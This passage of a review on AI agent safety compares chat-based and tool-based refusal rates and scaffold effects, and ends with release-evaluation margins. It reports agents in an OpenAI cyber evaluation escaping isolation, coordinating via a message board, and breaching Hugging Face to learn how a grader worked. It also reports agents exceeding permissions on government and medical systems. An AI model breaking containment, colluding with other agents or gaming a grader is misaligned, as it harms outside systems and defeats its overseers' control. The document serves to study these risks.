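The models still recognised harm when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues derived a measure of harmfulness from the models' internal activity during conversation and applied it to the requests with tools. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, scoring 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools. The gap was widest for the requests that measured as least harmful, which is worrying because a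 scaffold can split a harmful job into parts that look harmless.

Part of the gap may come from scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues used another model to judge the chat replies but looked for calls to particular functions in the tool setting. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, which is another weakness of the comparison.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, restricted the comparison to requests that a model had refused in chat. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and grouped them in threes. Each group put one request as plain chat, with tools, and with tools under added pressure from the user. Fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as a transfer with no approval number. If R is the set of requests a model refused in chat, their measure is

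Δ = (requests in R that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests in R)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but then made an unsafe call on about 150 (52%) of those 289.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Δ | Δ with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
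| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

The first value of Δ averages over three versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request). The last column covers only the version with explicit safety reminders. The reminders helped every model but did not eliminate unsafe calls in any.

Δ counts only the cases that got worse. With Mistral, Gemma and Command-R, unsafe calls were rarer overall (11 to 35% of requests) than failures to refuse in chat (33 to 56%), partly because the models often made no tool call at all. Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, and it also tended not to use tools for harmless work. Its low rate of unsafe calls may therefore reflect weak tool use more than caution. If so, the rate could rise as its successors get better at using tools.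 The requests were also worded differently in the two settings, because the tool versions named specific tools. These agents were minimal, with no memory or planning, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six larger commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models harmful and legitimate requests in six regulated fields, under three system prompts, and collected 17,420 usable results. They looked for runs in which a model refused in words but also made a forbidden tool call, and found 219 even with a system prompt that stressed safety. These runs occurred in all six models.

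"Refused in words while acting" is a slightly misleading description of these runs. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after the last tool call, and in most of the fields they counted any use of a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden. The 219 would therefore include a model that looked up the records, saw what they were and declined to hand them over. That is still a privacy breach, but it is milder than exporting the records.

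Cartagena and Teixeira also found that the wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. Whoever builds the scaffold writes that prompt. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, all six models leaked less personal data but attempted the calls just as often.

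### Safety training that stops at the chat window

One possible cause is training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that safety training usually compares different short text replies to short prompts, whereas training with tools mostly aims to make models more capable. A model could then learn to refuse in words without learning to hold back from acting.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe. The researchers took a misaligned model, one with harmful tendencies, and trained it with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of replies to shape the model. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat evaluations but remained misaligned in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. The experiment shows that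 training can repair a model only partially in this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in models that were not misaligned to begin with.

The explanation for the drop in refusals is plausible but unproven. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell whether the drop arises from initial training, safety training or training to use tools. Gupta and colleagues tried restoring the internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. This prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether.

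### Six models in three scaffolds

All these experiments add tools to a model that had none. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026, revised October), the largest controlled study of scaffolds themselves, found much smaller average effects. It tested six models on four benchmarks, first with a direct prompt and then in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis in advance.

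The benchmarks cover fairly ordinary kinds of misbehaviour:

- Bias (800 questions): does the model fall back on a stereotype when a passage doesn't say who did something?
- Truthfulness (817 questions): does it repeat common misconceptions?
- Refusal (500 prompts): does it refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that merely sound harmful?
- Sycophancy (500 questions): does it adopt the opinion of a user who has just described their own views?

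The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search limited to the prompt. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed each answer for safety and accuracy, and the model could revise it once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results.

With a direct prompt, 75.9% of responses were safe by the benchmarks' definitions. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic, both within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points, or about one more failure in every 14 questions.

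| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

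The averages hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 16.8 points worse and Llama 18.8 points better, while the average over five models moved by only 0.4. The sub-questions may explain some of this difference. When Opus repeated the user's politics or opinions in a sub-question, it resisted sycophancy 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it did not. Opus repeated these details on half the questions and Llama on only a quarter. Gringras found this correlation after the fact, and the questions where a model repeats such details may simply be harder.

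The critic's small average effect also combines gains and losses. The critic raised truthfulness by 4.1 points, but on bias questions whose passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. This drop is consistent with the critic encouraging the model to answer that it cannot tell. The benchmark counts that answer as a failure, though many people would call it excessive caution.

The refusal test is the closest to measuring misuse, and map-reduce seemed to improve safety on it, raising the score by 8.4 points. Much of this gain came from models refusing fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Combining both kinds of error in one score can make a scaffold look safer even when it lets more harmful requests through.

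### How much of the loss is measurement

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When map-reduce split a question, the answer options rarely reached the workers, the copies of the model that handled the parts. Gringras traced 150 runs, half of which began with visible options, and found options in none of the first worker's inputs, 3 of the second's 148 and 5 of the third's 125. The final step received the options but had to choose among them using the workers' answers to questions that rarely included them.

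Gringras then gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus had 189 safe answers with a direct prompt, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so the change recovered

(186 − 157) / (189 − 157) ≈ 91%

of the loss. The figure was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss on these questions. For most models, then, a large part of the apparent loss of safety came from a damaged question.

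A separate experiment gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Safety scores on the open-ended version were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy, while scores on a general knowledge test were 9.2 points lower. No scaffold had an average effect close to 19.6 points. A program graded the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while a model judged the free text, so the gaps can't be attributed to question format alone. Removing the answer options doesn't by itself explain the map-reduce loss either, since it raised the safety scores here.

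Instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras compared chains of four model calls that differed only in their instructions about what to check for. A strong instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. A strong instruction to look for misconceptions raised truthfulness for all six, by up to 18.7 points.

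Scoring rules can also produce false effects. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by keywords. That method agreed poorly with a model judge and would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. This is a reason to be cautious about any agent study that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", as Cartagena and Teixeira did for text refusals.

Gringras concludes that anyone who deploys these models with map-reduce will see the lower scores, but that the scores do not straightforwardly show weaker safety training. The near-zero results for the other two scaffolds are not evidence that agents are as safe as chat models. The ReAct agent could not affect anything outside its prompt and used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs, and the benchmarks included nothing like the hospital request.

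Gringras chose bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal because they have established benchmarks, most with fixed answer keys. The study does not test for help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception by the model, partly because such tests could reveal new ways to attack. If scores for simple properties depend this much on format, scores for dangerous ones may too, but this is conjecture. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which is a possible conflict of interest. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss falls to 5.6 points and remains clearly significant.

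### Scaffolds that make a model safer

A scaffold can also add checks that a bare model lacks. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and recombine scaffolds over 20 generations, starting from seven designed by people. At each generation the search favoured scaffolds with the best combinations of capability and safety. The safety score was the share of safe responses to a set of hostile prompts. Each of the three runs used a different capability test. The table compares the best score on each test by any starting scaffold with the score of the scaffold chosen at the end.

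| Capability test | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.0 → 62.0 | 40.8 → 86.0 | 87.2 → 83.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 → 84.0 | 40.8 → 84.4 | 87.2 → 76.0 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 32.4 → 36.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 87.2 → 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, the mean of relative increases of about 111%, 107% and 21% in three runs. They describe capability as maintained or improved, but the scaffold from the first run scored 16 points lower on reading than the best starting scaffold. Helpfulness fell somewhat in the two runs with large safety gains.

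One scaffold scored 95.2% on safety largely by declining to answer, and its helpfulness score fell to 49.6%. Rosser and Foerster excluded it from their main results. When they reversed the safety goal, the same search found scaffolds that kept their capability and were easier to attack. Their experiments used only text questions, so they don't show whether the safer designs would also prevent harmful tool calls. *MaMa* (2026), which pits an automated designer of agent systems against an automated attacker, also reports systems significantly safer than those from existing design methods.

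### What a chat score predicts

A chat-only safety score measures how a model answers people in conversation, which is how many people use models. A poor score is also a useful warning about how the model will behave as an agent, since none of the eight models in the AgentHarm comparison refused more often when told to act than it did in chat.

A good chat score is much less informative. Seven of those eight models refused between 89% and 99.8% of harmful requests in chat, but between 10% and 79% when told to act. The rank correlation between the two rates is only about 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few models, a correlation that small can't be distinguished from no relation. Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in chat, but less than half as often when told to act.

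A chat score doesn't reliably predict even whether bias and sycophancy will rise or fall when a scaffold is added. Gringras therefore recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold that people will use, including at least one scaffold that splits tasks, and checking that safety instructions reach every call to the model. A company with one product can do this, but it is harder for a model's developer because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note, other people build most of the scaffolds, and safety training in one may not carry over to another.

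The size of the gap in today's leading models is uncertain. The matched tests used open models, mostly small ones, or commercial models since replaced, and the widest gaps appeared with reasoning switched off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that training a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds makes it more resistant to harmful requests and reduces covert misbehaviour. Newer models trained this way might keep more of their safety behaviour when they gain tools, but a higher refusal rate in chat would not show this.

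## What large agent teams and real incidents show

The experiments so far mostly tested one agent at a time, for minutes or hours, on tasks researchers had prepared. Developers now also run thousands of agents together for days, and some agents have got into other people's live systems. These cases show what happens under conditions evaluators rarely test.

A single proof or break-in shows that a system can do it, but not how much the scaffold contributed. Measuring the scaffold's contribution requires a comparison run that changes only the scaffold, such as one agent with the same model and total number of tokens as the team. The developers' accounts of the cases below include no such run, and in the largest cases the model, budget and number of agents all changed together.

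### Two proofs by teams of agents

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question was whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

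According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, an average of at most about 13 million per agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

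The team's size was only one of several unusual conditions. The model was new and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. Staff gave different groups different forms of the question, reassigned agents from other problems and shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. OpenAI's benchmarks had already shown exceptional performance in mathematics, so the proof is hardly an example of a strong model that had tested poorly.

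In the same project, a team of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. This team solved a famous problem with about a hundredth as many agents as the Navier–Stokes team, which suggests that much of the success came from the new model. The comparison is imperfect because the Euler question may have been easier, and OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

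The same month, Anthropic's agents rewrote an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem, which mathematicians proved by 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents finished the job in 11 days, producing about six billion tokens of output and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If there were 50 agents, each wrote an average of about 120 million tokens, far more than the average for Navier–Stokes.

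Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which, so that agents could see what to prove next. This resembles the controlled studies, in which a new scaffold helped most when the old one lacked something the task needed. But the second team also inherited work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof, and the model may have changed between the attempts. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the proof possible, though it has an interest in that conclusion.

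Lean also rejects any step that does not follow from the previous ones. In the earlier formula for long tasks, this raises the share of errors noticed to close to 100%, which is possible in few other jobs. A team with such a checker need not be expensive. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to produce a checked proof of another well-known theorem, about sums of three primes, in three days.

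### Software projects beyond the measured horizon

Six months earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had noted a similar gap in software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Yet agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than the measured horizons suggested, since even 66 hours is less than two working weeks.

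Cotra's explanation is that very long projects usually consist of shorter ones. Debugging a single fault is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a team can split a year of work into parts and write down how they fit together. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might then make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a large project also rely on a shared understanding that written task descriptions don't capture. The failed first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem support that doubt.

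The three projects were also very well specified, unlike most of METR's tasks. A C compiler, for example, has a published standard and many existing programs to test it on. So the gap may come from the type of task as much as from the way developers organised the agents. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a limit on the size of project that agents can finish.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

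In July 2026, a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI turned into a real attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they could all install software from a service OpenAI hosted, and some found they could use it to leave messages for one another.

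METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

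The agents gained access to the open internet and found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They took under 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative control across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, a day after other agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

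The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but they had read the paper and expected a grader to reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the attack was aimed at getting solutions to the test, but METR found that the agents mainly sought information about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

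The agents divided the work among themselves. One acted as a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group information. Coordination often broke down, and some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left.

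METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes and sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably. The approximate numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the details of motive and organisation.

### How sharing changes the odds

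METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an attack needs k separate discoveries, and each of N agents has a chance q of making any one of them. If the agents cannot communicate, one agent has to make every discovery itself, and the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a chance of success of

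1 − (1 − qᵏ)ᴺ

If they share everything, each discovery has to be made only once by anyone in the group, and the chance of success is

[1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]ᵏ

The table uses three discoveries, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per agent.

| Agents | No communication | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1,200 | about 1 in 830,000 | 34% |
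| 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% |

An evaluator who ran 100 separate agents would almost certainly see no successful attack, and running 10,000 would barely change that. If those 10,000 agents could communicate, success would be nearly certain. At Hugging Face, one agent found credentials and later a way to read private data, and a different agent was the first to run commands on the company's servers.

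The figures are invented, and the formula overstates the group's chances. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so their chances are not independent, and real agents waste effort on conflicts and duplicated work. A single agent with a much larger budget might also make the discoveries one after another. METR's answer to this last point is that an agent that wrecks its own run to learn something needs another agent to use the result. But METR did not test how far a lone agent would get.

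### What OpenAI's earlier tests had found

OpenAI already had evidence that models were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. In its July statement, it cited AISI tests that showed this in models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model had no release evaluation because OpenAI did not plan to release it. ExploitGym was one of the tests meant to measure what the model could do.

The number of communicating agents appears to have been new, at least as a planned condition. OpenAI's official collaboration tool lets a model start a few helpers on the same task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions no earlier test in which hundreds of agents could exchange messages, but it is unclear whether the company had run one.

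Something similar had already happened by accident. During training in May, agents left notes for one another and reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, erasing the messages, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

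### Weak isolation, a new model or the team

Weak isolation best explains why the attack reached another company. A secure barrier would have prevented any number of agents from doing harm outside OpenAI. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning but had not applied it to these evaluations. It estimates in hindsight that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Still, a barrier only limits what agents can reach. When this one failed, the agents gained internet access and contact with one another, neither of which OpenAI had intended, and they were capable of using both.

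The new model matters too. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and nearly all the attacking agents ran on it. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the break-in techniques and copied some private data, but they could draw on what other agents had posted. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, we can't compare how likely each model was to join the attack.

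The evidence about the compute budget is better, because OpenAI gave different agents different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to use the message board, and some had far more than any of its products allow. Task difficulty also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

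OpenAI later ran one comparison of scaffolds, which gives some evidence against the idea that testing understates risk. It measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, both with the light instructions OpenAI uses in research and with the scaffold and standing prompt of its products. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the product setup. A customer who uses OpenAI's own scaffold may face much less risk than the evaluation suggested, but one who builds a scaffold from scratch may not get that protection. The experiments were preliminary and changed the prompt and the rest of the scaffold together. OpenAI's accounts also do not describe adding a message board used by many other agents, although messages from other agents had persuaded some hesitant agents to continue.

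On this evidence, the failure of isolation allowed the attack, and a persistent model with a very large budget made it likely. The team of agents probably took the attack further than one agent would have, but the only evidence for this is METR's judgement. Researchers could test it by running one model with and without a message board in a properly sealed copy of the environment. They would have to use a different model from the main one in the attack, because OpenAI has restricted access to that model and METR could not query it.

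### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's list

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an ordinary health research task got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026; Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the incident, which angered Australian officials. It is unclear what OpenAI's earlier evaluations of the agent found, or whether they included comparable access to live government websites. The case shows that an agent can exceed its permissions during harmless work, but not whether a test with a better scaffold would have predicted this.

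OpenAI began to list other cases in September. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, reports that the first six involved unreleased models during training and evaluation, and included hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online. By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes the latest four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The unreleased models may have had no release evaluation to compare with the incidents, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had deliberately tested models with similar access beforehand.

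The list doesn't give the total number of runs, so nobody can calculate a rate of misconduct from it. Nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand runs but very rare in a hundred million. The list is also incomplete. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German coding wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI believes the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

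Other developers' agents have also exceeded their instructions. AAP reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions during tests. But published incidents are a poor basis for comparing companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, probably because Anthropic published more detail.

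## Whether an evaluation at release can bound later risk

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board and an internet connection that OpenAI had not meant to give them. Customers give agents new tools and permissions deliberately, often long after the developer has finished its tests. The argument for assessing a model's risk again at that point has three premises:

1. The risk from a model depends on its affordances as well as its ability.
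2. Its affordances change after release.
3. Tests at release cannot cover every set of affordances the model will later have.

The argument is that if all three premises hold, a release evaluation cannot settle a model's risk, and someone must reassess that risk when the model's affordances change. The evidence for the first two premises is strong. The third is true but does not by itself imply the conclusion, because evaluators can sometimes draw conclusions about a setup they have not tested.

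### A new permission without a new ability

In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, traced the harm an AI system might do back to its causes. They worked at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems. Harm comes from a system's behaviour, which depends on the affordances it has, on what it can do and on what it is inclined to do. They distinguish three kinds of capability:

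- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do if it had any affordances whatever.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus anything it could do with further affordances that it can obtain from its present position.

If a model knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is only an absolute capability. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate a reachable capability with GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could use a browser to find an online calculator.

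Let A be the affordances a system has, and D(A) everything it could do with exactly those. Its contextual capabilities are D(A). Its reachable capabilities combine D(A′) for every set A′ that it could obtain starting from A, and its absolute capabilities combine D(A′) for every possible set. Therefore

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A new permission enlarges A, so the first two sets can grow while the third stays the same. Potential harm can therefore rise with no change in ability.

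Suppose the online shop from the earlier example uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month, and the agent wrongly approves 0.2% of them, each for the largest amount allowed. At first it only drafts refunds of up to $500, and a clerk catches 95% of its mistakes. The expected monthly loss is

10,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 × $500 = $500

| What the agent may do | Wrong refunds paid per month | Expected loss |
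|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds of up to $500 for a clerk to approve | 1 | $500 |
| Pay refunds of up to $500 itself | 20 | $10,000 |
| Pay refunds of up to $5,000 itself | 20 | $100,000 |

The model and its error rate are the same in every row, but the loss grows 200-fold. The loss in the last row is probably too low, since a higher limit would attract more fraud. Removing a permission reduces the loss. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data.

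Some harms require very few affordances. A model that can explain how to make a weapon needs only a reader to cause harm. Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system interacts with as an affordance. Under that definition, harm still depends on affordances, but the term becomes very broad. They also note that a highly capable system might turn a small affordance into a large one, for example by persuading the researchers at its only terminal to connect it to the internet. At OpenAI, a service for installing software was enough to give a system wider access. A list of granted permissions is therefore a poor guide to what a strong agent can reach.

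### What changes after release

Better scaffolds can appear at any time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an example from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. In the first tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. Researchers at Google's Project Zero then built a new scaffold, Naptime. With it, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

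The set-up can also change while the software stays the same. AISI notes that as prices fall, ordinary users can afford larger token budgets. An organisation may also give an agent more responsibility, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that this can leave the findings of an initial evaluation incomplete.

Some systems stay the same. A hospital, for example, could run one version of a model for years in one scaffold, with the same permissions and budget. The second premise applies best to general-purpose models that many customers build on, because the models' developers do not choose most of the scaffolds.

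### Testing with a heavier load

No evaluator can test a scaffold that does not exist yet, so the third premise is hard to deny. But evaluators can test a very strong agent, and if it fails at a dangerous task, agents with worse tools and smaller budgets will probably fail too. Engineers use the same reasoning when they test a bridge with a load heavier than any they will allow.

Let h be the time horizon measured at release, g the largest factor by which later users could lengthen it, and T the horizon at which the model becomes dangerous. The release evaluation is sufficient, as far as ability is concerned, if

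g × h < T

Evaluators can reduce g by working harder on elicitation before release and cover the rest with a safety margin. This is the best argument that an evaluation at release can bound later risk, but it depends on knowing g.

In 2024, METR published guidelines for measuring what other people could get from a model with moderate further effort, without doing all of that work in advance. METR recommends training the model to follow instructions and use tools, then giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and manage tasks longer than its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the score should come from the best.

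The evaluator then reads the record of each failed run and sorts the failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, but leaves any failures that remain on the test |
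| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on practice tasks |

METR classifies refusals as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. This makes sense for measuring ability, but the resulting score overstates the risk from a model whose refusals persist.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents go on to achieve. It described the guidelines as reasoned guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

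According to METR's protocol (2024), if a developer's own team tries for a month and cannot greatly improve a model, that is moderately good evidence that nobody else can do so without a large effort. But METR cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress in building agents may later make the improvement easy. More work before release can reduce the first problem but not the second.

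Under the same protocol, the evaluator measures the model's score, adjusts it by a margin for later improvements, and compares the result with the danger threshold. The margin depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who plans to train a larger model has to allow for the extra training, and one who plans to publish the weights has to allow for anyone's fine-tuning.

### A threefold margin that was too small

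Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when its 80% time horizon on cyber tasks reaches 8 hours. The developer measures a horizon of 2 hours and applies a threefold margin:

3 × 2 hours = 6 hours

This is below 8 hours, so the model passes. A customer then runs it with a larger token budget, and its horizon is 14 hours. The true value of g was at least

14 / 2 = 7

A margin of more than four would have been enough to fail the model, but covering the whole gain required a sevenfold margin.

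The threshold is invented, but the two horizons are AISI's estimates for the frontier at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For the less capable model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, a threefold margin would have predicted only 2 hours, but this error would not have mattered because both figures are below the threshold. A wrong margin leads to a wrong decision only when the predicted and true horizons fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

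Here the developer could have avoided most of the guesswork by testing with 50 million tokens, which cost AISI about $10 per run on average. The margin would then have needed to cover only what the test left out, such as better scaffolds and even larger token budgets. Applying the full threefold margin to the high-budget result could count some of the gain twice. It would raise the second model's 4 hours to 12 and might block a safe model.

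### Forecasts of later gains

A developer who cannot test a future improvement has to estimate its size. Most of the data describe past improvements, whose sizes vary widely. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's training added about 26 points and METR's scaffolds added 8. The Naptime scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14.

Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, tried to turn the compute-equivalent gains in Davidson and colleagues' review into a trend over time, to estimate how much more capable an openly released or stolen model would become as people added tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient. Two of the gaps they identified are especially important for a safety margin. An average over many benchmarks may be a poor guide to dangerous tasks, and nobody knew how well the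 improvements combine. If one technique doubles a horizon and another triples it, together they might multiply it by six, or by barely more than three.

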